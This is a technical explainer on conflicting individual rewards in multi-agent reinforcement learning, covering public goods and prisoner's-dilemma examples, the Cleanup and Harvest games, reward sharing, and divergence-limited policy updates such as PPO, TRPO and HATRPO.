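# Conflicting individual rewards in multi-agent learning, and policy-divergence constraints as a remedy

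## How individual and collective goals come apart when agents learn

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent often has its own reward. A traffic-light controller may learn to shorten the queue at its own junction, and a company in a simulated economy may learn to raise its own profit. Every agent can get better at raising its own reward while the group ends up worse off than if the agents had cooperated. Sometimes every individual agent ends up worse off too. One family of remedies limits how far an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, may move from a reference policy.

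### Learning from reward

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In a neural network, these probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the agent learns by changing them. The agent's return is the total reward it collects. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

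Policy-gradient methods raise the expected return in small steps. The agent first runs its current policy and records what happens. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action the agent took, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimated direction of the update as

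g = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, A is the estimated advantage, and ∇ is the direction of parameter change that most rapidly increases the quantity that follows. The formula includes only the agent's own reward, through A.

### One reward for each agent

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces everything hard about multi-agent learning to replacing the single-agent model's one action with a joint action and its one reward with a list of rewards. Each agent then has its own expected return, which depends on every agent's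 policy, so the learning as a whole does not maximise any single number.

An agent's individual return is the discounted sum of its own rewards. The collective return, or social welfare, is the sum of all the individual returns. Some researchers use the average instead, but the best joint policy is the same either way.

Many practitioners run a single-agent algorithm for each agent and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is exactly right as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed. During training, however, those policies change, so each agent's problem changes as it learns and the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold.

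The severity of this problem depends on how the agents' rewards are related. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, distinguish three cases. In a shared-reward game, all agents receive the same reward, so individual and collective goals coincide. In an opposed game, the rewards sum to zero, so there is no collective return to improve. A mixed-motive game is anything in between.

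Shared rewards don't guarantee success either. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents each pick one of three actions and can settle on outcomes worth 10, 6 or 4 to both. While the partner is still exploring at random, the action that leads to 10 yields −3.33 on average, because mismatches are penalized, and the action that leads to 4 yields 1.33, so independent learners settle on the outcome worth 4. A convention or a shared signal could fix this coordination failure. In mixed-motive games, the goals themselves cause the problem. These games are guaranteed to have an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, but the equilibrium may be bad for every agent.

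### A public goods game with two players

A small example makes this concrete. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, use a game in which two players each have a budget of 1 and choose how much of it to contribute to a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally. If a₁ and a₂ are the contributions, player i receives

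1 − aᵢ + 0.75 (a₁ + a₂)

With all-or-nothing contributions, a player's payoff comes out as follows.

| | Other player contributes 1 | Other player contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player contributes 1** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Player contributes 0** | 1.75 | 1 |

Two full contributors get 1.5 each, and two non-contributors get 1 each. But whatever the other player does, a player gets 0.25 more by keeping its money. This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse when nobody cooperates than when everyone does.

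The same conflict appears in the gradients. If a player raises its contribution slightly, its own payoff changes at the rate −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so a learner that follows its own gradient lowers its contribution. The other player's payoff changes at the rate +0.75, because that player gets half of the increase in the pot without contributing more. The summed payoff therefore changes at the rate +0.5, so a learner that follows the collective gradient raises its contribution. The two gradients differ by the 0.75 that goes to the other player, which is not part of the learner's reward.

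Gradient conflict occurs when the update that raises an agent's own return lowers the collective return. A real policy has many parameters, so each gradient is a list of numbers. Kim and Sycara multiply the individual and collective gradients entry by entry and add up the products, and a negative total means conflict. In the public goods game, each gradient has one entry, so the total is −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125.

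Larger versions of the game work the same way. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) draws on an experiment with human players in which groups of four received 40 tokens each. Each token put into the pool became 1.6 tokens, which the four players split equally, so the giver got back only 0.4. Whenever a contributed token returns less than 1 to its giver but more than 1 to the group, a purely self-interested player contributes nothing, and the group is worse off.

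A simulation about a common good is not necessarily a dilemma, though. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) studied InvestESG, a simulated economy in which companies can spend capital on slowing climate change. They compared how a company's spending affects its own expected capital with how it affects the total capital of all companies. The cost is the same in both calculations, but the first counts only the company's own benefit, while the second counts the benefit to every company. The first therefore leaves out part of the benefit, like the missing 0.75 in the public goods game. They measured the harm with the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable collective return divided by that of the worst equilibrium (3 / 2 = 1.5 in the public goods game). At the simulator's default settings their estimate was close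 to 1, so selfish learning barely reduced the collective return. InvestESG became a real dilemma only after they made climate spending 70 times as effective.

### What learners do in such games

Li and colleagues ran the two-player game 50 times, with 100 learning steps per run. The summed payoff is 2 when neither player contributes and 3 at best. Players who followed their own payoff reached a summed payoff of 2.32 on average, which corresponds to an average joint contribution of about 0.63 out of 2 under the payoff formula. Players who followed the summed payoff reached 2.81. Neither group fully reached its end point, which may be because 100 steps is short.

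There is also a proof. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a population of policy-gradient learners who play a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known two-player social dilemma. With payoff parameters b = 0.75 and c = 0.25, their game is the table above with 0.75 subtracted from every entry, and a constant like that has no effect on the average direction of learning. If x is an agent's probability of cooperating, x changes on average at a rate proportional to

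x² (1 − x)² × (return after cooperating − return after defecting)

The first two factors are never negative and only slow the movement when a policy is close to certain. The difference in returns therefore determines the sign, and it is negative when agents always keep the same partner or always switch. Russell and colleagues prove that, under either rule, the average dynamics lead the whole population to pure defection from any starting mix of policies.

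Other rules for choosing partners can change the result. If agents stay together only after both have cooperated, cooperating leads to more cooperative partners later, and cooperation can rise. This works only if the agents differ enough in how likely they are to cooperate, since otherwise there are no better partners to find. For episodes of two rounds, Russell and colleagues require b times the variance of the cooperation probabilities to exceed 2c. The variance can't be larger than 0.25, so with the payoffs in the table the product is at most 0.19, below the required 0.5. Longer episodes loosen the requirement.

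*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports another exception, for repeated games in which policies can respond to the partner's last move. Selfish gradient learners in a population sustained nearly optimal payoffs when their learning rates varied, but defected unconditionally when the rates were uniform. An isolated pair defected even with noise in the learning. Two plain learners therefore usually end up defecting against each other, and avoiding this without changing the algorithm requires a population with varied learning rates.

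Training every agent on the collective return would remove the conflict, but it can leave particular agents worse off. In a second two-player example, Li and colleagues found that learning on the summed reward moved towards the collective maximum without accounting for player 1's own reward, which rose and fell along the way. Kim and Sycara raise the same concern about larger games such as Cleanup, where some agents trained this way may spend all their time cleaning a river while others collect the apples. If the agents belong to different owners, the owners of the disadvantaged agents have little reason to agree to such training.

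### Limiting how far a policy moves

Algorithms that limit how much a policy changes come from single-agent learning, where they solve a different problem. Each update uses advantages estimated from data that the old policy collected, and these estimates become unreliable once the new policy behaves very differently. Schulman and colleagues observed that optimising repeatedly on the same data often produces "destructively large policy updates".

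Limiting movement requires a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

KL(P, Q) = sum over actions of P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. Suppose a player of the public goods game contributes its whole budget with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, and an update raises that probability to 0.6. The divergence from the old policy to the new is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. A jump from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the probability four times as much but has a divergence of 0.51, about 25 times as large. The order of the policies also matters. Measured from the new policy to the old, the divergence for the same jump is 0.37. The first update that Schulman and colleagues plot for a simulated hopping robot has a divergence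 of about 0.02.

The strictest way to use this measure is to set a hard limit on it. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) looks for the policy with the best estimated improvement among those whose average divergence from the current policy is at most some δ. These policies form the trust region, where updates are treated as safe. The second way is to subtract a penalty of β times the divergence from the objective, which allows a larger change when the gain outweighs the penalty. The theory behind TRPO, a lower bound on the improvement from an update, supports a penalty, but Schulman and colleagues explain that one value of β rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem. In one variant, they adjust β during training, doubling it after an update that exceeds a target divergence by more than half and halving it after one that falls well short.

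Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), their main proposal and now a standard algorithm, usually works without any explicit divergence. It looks at the ratio r between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range by the nearest edge, and ε is typically 0.2. Take the player who contributes with probability 0.5. Its average payoff lies halfway between the two options, so contributing has an advantage of −0.125 and keeping the money has +0.125. The update makes keeping the money more probable. Once that probability reaches 0.6, its ratio is 1.2, the ratio for contributing is 0.8, and the objective offers no further gain. The player has moved by a divergence of 0.02.

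Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it does not bound the ratio or the divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, so a policy can still overshoot. In practice it works well. Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds (independent training runs) each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74, the best fixed penalty 0.72, and no restriction at all −0.39. All seven tasks have a single agent, so these results are evidence about stable learning, not cooperation.

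Multi-agent versions of PPO often use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, but each finished policy acts only on its own agent's observations. The extra information goes into the critic, which estimates returns and, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, is no longer needed after training. A better-informed critic does not resolve the conflict of goals because, as Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, such methods still optimise only each agent's own return.

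### The choice of reference policy

Limiting the size of a policy update doesn't reverse its direction either. Suppose each player of the public goods game maximises their own expected payoff minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, with weight β = 1 and the new policy as the first argument of the divergence. The best policy's log-odds of contributing, ln( p / (1 − p) ), then equal those of the reference policy minus 0.25, which is the size of the selfish gradient.

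If the reference is the player's own previous policy, as in PPO, it changes as the player learns. Starting from 0.5, the probability of contributing falls to 0.44 after one update and 0.08 after ten, and it keeps falling towards zero. Each player ends up with little more than 1. If the reference stays fixed at 0.5, the probability stops falling at 0.44 and each player's expected reward is 1.22. If the fixed reference contributes with probability 0.9, as a policy trained for the team might, the probability stops at about 0.88 and each player's expected reward is 1.44.

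That last result depends on both players keeping to the penalty. A player who drops it and contributes nothing while the other stays at 0.88 has an expected payoff of 1.66, so somebody has to impose the constraint or the players need a reason to accept it. All three calculations used the same selfish gradient and penalty strength, and differed only in the reference policy. The first question about any such method is therefore which reference it uses: the agent's own previous policy, a policy trained for the team, the behaviour that other agents ask of it, or the way people play.

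## Self-interested learners in the Cleanup and Harvest games

In the public goods game, a player cooperates by making a single choice, but cooperation elsewhere usually takes many steps, and its benefits come later and go partly to others. Researchers study this harder kind of cooperation in two small simulated worlds, Cleanup and Harvest. They can also use these games to test the most obvious remedy, which is to give every agent the group's reward. If that always worked, there would be little reason to constrain the agents' policies.

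### The rules

In both games, several agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that takes it, and the basic rules give no other reward. Agents see only the squares near them.

The Cleanup map has a river and an orchard. Waste accumulates in the river, and apples grow faster when the river is cleaner. An agent can remove waste by firing a cleaning beam, but it earns nothing for this and can't pick apples in the meantime. If every agent stays in the orchard, the apples stop growing and nobody earns anything. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) uses a version in which agents can also fire a second beam to punish each other.

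In Harvest, also called Commons Harvest, an apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby, so a patch that agents have picked bare never recovers. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such games that runs on graphics processors, provides three Harvest maps. On the Open map, every agent can reach every patch. The Closed map has two rooms of apples, each with a single entrance that one agent can defend by zapping intruders back to a starting point. On the Partnership map, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents.

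### Cooperation as a property of whole policies

A single step in these games is neither cooperative nor selfish. An agent that leaves the orchard may be on its way to clean the river, or it may just be exploring. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore classed whole policies as cooperating or defecting. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game in which such policies, played against each other, produce the payoffs of an ordinary two-player dilemma. Let R be each player's return when both cooperate, P when both defect, S the return of a cooperator who meets a defector, and T the return of that defector. The conditions are

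R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, a motive Leibo and colleagues call greed. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive they call fear. The public goods game has R = 1.5, P = 1, S = 0.75 and T = 1.75, so it meets every condition and gives players both motives.

With more than two agents, the payoff of each choice depends on how many others cooperate. Guo and colleagues measured this by mixing varying numbers of cooperators, trained in runs where every agent received the group's reward, and defectors, trained in runs where each agent received only its own. They found that the incentive to defect in Cleanup is greed. Apples need at least three cleaners to grow, and once enough agents are cleaning, another agent earns more by picking. In Harvest the incentive is fear, since an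 agent does better by holding back if all the others do, but not if some of them are already stripping the patches.

On the Open map, one defector can do severe damage by eating the last apple the cooperators have left in each patch. The Closed map withstands a single defector better, since an agent that has emptied one room still has to find the entrance to the other. Restraint in Harvest could therefore sustain itself once every agent practised it, whereas in Cleanup the incentive to stop cleaning is strongest when cooperation is going well.

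### How selfish learning goes wrong

At the start of training, agents act roughly at random. In Cleanup, some of their beams hit the river, a few apples grow, and whichever agents are in the orchard collect them. The learning algorithm credits each agent's actions with the reward that agent later receives. Actions in the orchard are therefore reinforced, while cleaning is reinforced only if the cleaner gets back in time to eat some of the apples it helped to grow. So each agent learns to free ride, spending more of its time picking apples and relying on the others to clean.

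When all the agents do this, the river fills with waste. If one agent then goes back to cleaning, no apples grow, because that takes at least three cleaners. The agent earns zero whether it cleans or not, so its gradient doesn't push it toward either choice.

In Harvest, the benefit of leaving an apple uneaten arrives late and goes mostly to others. Suppose that leaving the last apple of a patch allows three more to grow 50 steps later. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Leibo and colleagues used in their own games, a reward 50 steps away counts for 0.61, so the three apples are worth about 1.8 now and a lone agent should wait. But if six agents are equally likely to pick each apple, the agent that waits can expect only 0.3, which is less than the 1 it gets by eating the apple at once. The remaining 1.5 goes to the other five agents and does not appear in the waiting agent's gradient.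 The 0.3 is also an overestimate, since another agent may eat the apple it left.

The agents also learn at the same time, so the environment each one faces keeps changing. An agent that tries restraint while its neighbours are still greedy learns that restraint doesn't increase its reward, and it may have abandoned it by the time the neighbours would have reciprocated.

Self-interested learners can also end up with a lower joint reward in a simple model, without neural networks or a complicated map. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models two foragers on a line with a small known reward at one end and a larger undiscovered one at the other. Foragers at the same end split its reward. Each forager decides only how often to explore, and after each game it shifts that rate slightly in whichever direction raises its own payoff. With the far reward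 four steps away and 2.1 times as large, 83% of starting points led to both foragers exploring. Together they then earned 84% of what they would have earned at the best stable outcome, in which one explores and the other stays put.

### The founding experiments

Leibo and colleagues ran their main experiment in Gathering, a simpler apple game with two players. A player who hits the other twice with a beam removes that player from the game for a while. Hitting earns no reward directly, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers trained the players for 40 million steps while varying how quickly apples came back and how long a hit player stayed out. Players learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer, and less often when apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When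 further learning changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it.

A second game, Wolfpack, rewards two predators for being close together when one of them catches the prey. Policies trained in Gathering and in Wolfpack both gave the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues found that the same change to the set-up encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. A payoff table therefore isn't enough to predict what learners will do in a sequential game.

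Apples in Gathering regrow on a timer whatever the players do, so nobody can overharvest. Perolat and colleagues (2017) made overharvesting possible in a game where apples regrow at a rate proportional to the number of apples nearby. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) also calls this game Gathering. Perolat and colleagues also defined four measures of how a group fares, which Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, lists as efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Hughes and colleagues (2018) introduced Cleanup in work on agents that dislike unequal rewards.

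Nearly a decade after Gathering, Guo and colleagues benchmarked agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, each on its own reward. In Cleanup, their average return was 0. On the three Harvest maps, it was between 67 and 71, about a fifth of the 338 to 420 reached by agents trained on the group's reward. On Harvest's Open map, agents trained on their own rewards left about one apple standing, compared with about 24 for agents trained on the group's reward.

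### Giving everyone the group's reward

The best case for shared reward comes from a different kind of game. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader. A capture gave a reward of 50, and every step without one gave a penalty of 0.1. In one condition, only the pursuer that made the capture received the 50. In the other, all three received the sum of the pursuers' rewards.

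During training, Grupen and colleagues lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's. A faster pursuer can catch the evader alone by running straight at it. Once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, those with individual rewards quickly got worse, doing no better than if each had chased it greedily. Those with a shared reward maintained their capture rate at speeds as low as half the evader's. Two of them had learned to herd the evader towards the third, although this left one pursuer with most of the captures.

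Cleanup and Harvest allow a finer test, because Guo and colleagues varied the degree of sharing. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it learns from

s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the other agents

The table shows the average return for different values of the weight that this sum gives to each other agent's reward, relative to the weight on the agent's own. At 0 each agent is purely selfish, and at 1 all agents receive the same signal.

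| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| **Harvest, Open** | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| **Harvest, Closed** | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| **Harvest, Partnership** | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Some sharing helps in every row. In Harvest, full sharing gives the highest return, though on the Closed and Partnership maps most of the gain is reached by a sharing ratio of 0.5. In Cleanup, full sharing gives little more than half of the best return. The standard deviation between Cleanup runs is 340 at a ratio of 0.5 and 90 at full sharing, but the gap of 810 between full sharing and the best return is much larger than either.

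The public goods game shows why partial sharing can be enough. If a player's reward includes the other player's payoff with weight w, the player's gradient for contributing changes from −0.25 to −0.25 + 0.75w, which is positive once w exceeds one third. Beyond that point, more sharing mixes more of other agents' rewards into each agent's learning signal without changing which choice is best.

This mixing makes credit assignment, the problem of working out which action led to which reward, harder when an agent's reward depends mostly on what others did. Guo and colleagues also point to lazy agents, which receive a good reward while contributing nothing and so have little incentive to improve.

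### Large teams and blurred credit

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) prove one result in favour of teams and one against large teams. Their example is a world with two places, where visiting the first gives no reward but makes the second give a reward once. Cleaning the river is similar. An agent on its own has trouble learning to visit the first place because it gets no immediate reward for doing so. If a teammate is collecting a reward at the second place at that moment, the agent receives a share just as it visits the first. Radke and colleagues prove that in some environments, having more teammates makes this coincidence more likely.

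The team reward is the average of the members' rewards, so it approaches a constant as the team grows. If the members' rewards vary independently and equally, an agent's own reward accounts for half the variance of the team reward in a pair, but only a sixth in a team of six. Radke and colleagues prove that the information the team reward carries about the members' actions falls to zero as the team grows without limit. Long before that limit, the reward may carry too little information for agents to learn from.

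The experiments fit the theory. In an enlarged version of the two-place world, a lone agent reached 25% of the best possible return and a pair reached 67%, with smaller and smaller gains as teams grew further. In Cleanup, with ten runs for each team size, teams of two and four earned the most, and half their members cleaned while half picked apples. In a team of six, three agents became cleaners, but two of them worked the same stretch of river and added few apples.

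However, crowding may explain some of the falling reward in Cleanup, which makes it weaker evidence. The team was the whole population, so a larger team also put more agents in the same orchard. The behavior of the two cleaners on one stretch of river is stronger evidence, because crowding in the orchard does not explain why they failed to divide the river between them.

### Partly selfish agents

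The credo study avoids this problem by keeping the number of agents fixed at six. Radke and colleagues define a credo as three weights, adding up to 1, that an agent places on its own reward, the average reward of its team and the average reward of the whole population. The six agents formed three teams of two and learned with PPO. In each setting, all agents had the same credo, and training was repeated with eight seeds.

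Fully selfish agents earned the least. Agents that optimized only the population's average reward earned 230.3 per episode. Agents that weighted their own reward at 0.2 and the population's at 0.8 earned 305.5, or 33% more.

The difference came from the division of labour. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners received an equal share of everything the pickers collected, so none of them had much reason to leave the river, and the group stayed in this poor arrangement. With a small weight on their own reward, two more agents moved to the orchard. The two remaining cleaners kept the river clean enough for four pickers to collect about 600 apples each. (Those counts come from a single run and would imply an average of 400, so the other runs must have done less well.)

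Sharing rewards with one partner worked nearly as well. Agents that weighted their own reward at 0.2 and their team's at 0.8 earned 299.4, because in two of the three teams one member cleaned while the other picked apples.

The population average includes a partly selfish agent's own reward, so in the best setting its own apple counts for 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 and another agent's apple for 0.8/6 = 0.13. The ratio is 0.4, close to the 0.5 at which Guo and colleagues' agents did best in Cleanup. The best degree of sharing was therefore similar in two separate implementations of the game.

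Harvest favours full reward sharing, but Cleanup doesn't. One plausible reason is that all agents in Harvest have the same task, which is to harvest with restraint, whereas Cleanup needs some agents to clean and others to pick. An agent that gets the same reward in either role receives only a weak signal about which role needs more agents.

In all of these experiments, someone sets each agent's reward. A single developer training the whole group can do that, but Radke and colleagues note that fully prosocial agents may not be possible when different manufacturers design them.

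### Hidden gifts

Agents can fail to cooperate even when none of them has anything to lose by cooperating. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other. The partner sees only the nine squares around itself and can't tell whether the key it finds is a gift or was there from the start.

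An agent that has opened its door loses nothing by giving up the key, so the task separates credit assignment from conflicting interests. Malenfant and Richards tried nine algorithms with ten seeds each, including PPO and several methods designed for cooperative teams. With all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. The PPO-based agents still learned to open their own doors, but agents trained with several of the team methods stopped doing even that. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

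Telling each agent which action it had just taken did help. Agents trained by a plain policy gradient then opened both doors far more often than agents acting at random, though their success varied widely. PPO and the team methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards suggest, but did not establish, that the clipping in PPO may be partly responsible, since the value of dropping the key changes as the partner learns. If they are right, limiting how far a policy moves can itself hinder cooperation.

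### When a language model writes the policy

In 2026, Gallego achieved high scores in these games with a quite different approach. A language model writes a Python program that chooses an agent's actions, and all ten agents run that program. The simulator runs a few episodes, then the model revises the code based on the results. This cycle happens three times. Gallego's version of Cleanup is harsher than the basic one because each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1.

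Gallego measured efficiency, the total reward of all agents per time step. Programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2.75 when the feedback included measures such as equality and sustainability, and 1.79 when it included only the average reward. A simple reinforcement learner reached −0.16. Gallego argues that the extra measures help because a poor average can mean either too few cleaners or too many. Low sustainability indicates too few, and low equality indicates too many. However, each setting had only three runs, and the ranges overlap (1.44 to 3.49 with the extra measures, 1.16 to 2.57 without them).

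The comparison with the learner is also uneven because the programs can read the whole map and call ready-made path-finding functions. More importantly, all ten agents run the same code and the model is instructed to raise the average reward, so no agent has a separate interest to pursue. In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) acknowledges that this replaces the dilemma with a joint scheduling problem of who cleans, where and when.

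The conflict goes away when the agents share a reward as well as code, but identical code alone would not remove it. In the training runs that Guo and colleagues plot, all the agents shared one policy network, and individual rewards still often led to low returns because each action got credit only for the reward of the agent that took it.

In the follow-up, a second AI agent rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions that the policy-writing model received. This raised efficiency in Cleanup from 1.93 to 3.20 with Gemini and from 0.86 to 3.12 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the target was total reward, the programs made some agents clean permanently. With Gemini, the worst-off agent scored −211 on average. An agent that did nothing could have expected about 0, so the worst-off agent's owner would have had good reason to replace its code.

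When the target was instead the return of the worst-off agent, the Gemini programs rotated the cleaning duty. The worst-off agent then had a return of 290, and efficiency fell by only 1%, to 3.16. With Claude Sonnet, the same change lowered efficiency more, from 3.12 to 2.57. Even when the programs rotate the work, an agent whose owner can change its code has no reason to keep cleaning, so whoever writes the shared program has to be able to make everyone run it.

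## Limiting how far each agent moves from its previous policy

A limit on the size of each policy update is easier to introduce than a shared program because an owner can apply it to a single agent. Owners also have a selfish reason to do so, since large updates can ruin a policy. If all agents share one reward and update in turn, such limits can guarantee that the group's return never falls, but they only slow the loss of cooperation when each agent has its own reward.

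### What a single update can cost

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, gives a lower bound on the return after an update:

new return ≥ old return + expected advantage − C × KL(old policy, new policy)

The expected advantage is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, added up over the states that the old policy visits, with later states counting for less. The divergence is the one in the state where the two policies differ most. The constant is

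C = 4γ × max|A| / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and max|A| is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.

The last term accounts for the new policy possibly reaching states that the old policy's data cover poorly. In a game with a single decision, γ is 0, so C is 0 and the bound becomes an equality.

Halving a small step roughly halves the expected advantage but cuts the divergence to about a quarter. So if any change of policy has a positive expected advantage, a small enough step in that direction raises the return. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side can never lower the return, because it can always keep the old policy, which makes both added terms zero.

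The steps that this argument justifies are tiny, however. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so a divergence of 0.02 costs 792 times the largest advantage. The expected advantage can't exceed 100 times that number. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and caps the average divergence at some δ, which allows larger updates but weakens the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that one capped update can lower the return by at most

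√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage in any single state. A tighter cap therefore limits the possible loss, but improvement is no longer certain. Researchers still build on the original result. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a version of it in a study of reinforcement learning for language models.

### Safe steps that do harm together

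The bound assumes one learner in an otherwise unchanging environment. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong with two learners. Each agent picks a number, and both receive the product as their reward. An agent draws its number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and learns only where to centre the curve. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres, so a cap of 0.5 lets each agent move its centre by up to 1. The table shows what happens when both agents move the full distance.

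| Who updates | Centre of agent 1 | Centre of agent 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Agent 2 only | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Either update alone raises the reward, but the two together lower it. The agents receive the same reward, so their interests don't conflict. The reward falls because each agent chose the best response to its partner's current policy, which is about to change.

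The cap in this example is much looser than those in Kuba and colleagues' experiments. With a cap below 0.125, a simultaneous update from the same starting point would raise the reward. But repeated small simultaneous steps move both centres towards 0, where the expected reward and both agents' gradients are zero.

MAPPO, the most common multi-agent version of PPO, updates all agents at once. A centrally trained critic estimates one advantage for the joint action. MAPPO multiplies that advantage by each agent's ratio of new to old action probability, and clips each ratio separately. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO with simple modifications and little tuning matched established methods on four cooperative benchmarks, including StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi.

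*TeamFlowRL* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to policies that produce an action by gradually reshaping random noise. It clips each agent's ratio separately because clipping the product of all the ratios would make one agent's limit depend on how much the others had changed. Training improved the starting policies, which had learned only from recorded data, in all 51 combinations of task and dataset, by 47.3% on average. This is evidence for further training with a team reward, but not for clipping in particular.

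MAPPO agents usually share one set of parameters, which can hurt performance when they need different roles. Kuba and colleagues consider a game that pays 1 if the first half of the agents choose one action and the second half choose the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If all agents have the same action probabilities, the best they can do is choose each action with probability 0.5, which earns 2/2ⁿ on average with n agents, or 0.5 for two agents and about 0.002 for ten. The proof assumes that the shared policy can't distinguish between agents, so a network that also receives each agent's number as an input could still assign the roles.

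### Updating one agent at a time

The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is for agents to update in turn, each taking account of the changes already made. Kuba and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO). It relies on a way of splitting the advantage of a joint action into one part per agent:

A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₂, given a₁) + … + Aₙ(aₙ, given a₁ to aₙ₋₁)

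Each part is the amount one agent's action adds to the expected return, given the actions the earlier agents have chosen and with the later agents still following their old policies. The equation holds for any ordering of the agents and any team reward, because each part is a difference between two expected returns and the intermediate returns cancel when the parts are summed.

In the example, agent 1's move adds 0.25 on average, and agent 2's move then adds 0.75. Together they account for the whole rise from −0.06 to 0.94. When both agents move at once, agent 2's move is expected to add 0.25, but after agent 1's change it subtracts 0.75.

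The divergence splits in a similar way. Because the agents choose their actions independently, the divergence of the joint policy is at most the sum of the individual divergences. The bound for the team therefore becomes a sum with one term per agent, and each round of updates works as follows:

1. The agents collect data with their current policies, and the algorithm estimates the joint advantage.
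2. The algorithm draws a random order.
3. The first agent chooses the policy that maximises its own part of the expected advantage minus C times its own divergence.
4. Each later agent does the same, given the new policies of those before it.

Any agent can make its term zero by keeping its policy unchanged, so no term is ever negative and the team's return never falls. Kuba and colleagues also prove that, if every update order has a fixed chance of being chosen, the joint policies that the process approaches are equilibria. These equilibria may still be poor, like the outcome worth 4 in Garrido-Merchán's coordination game.

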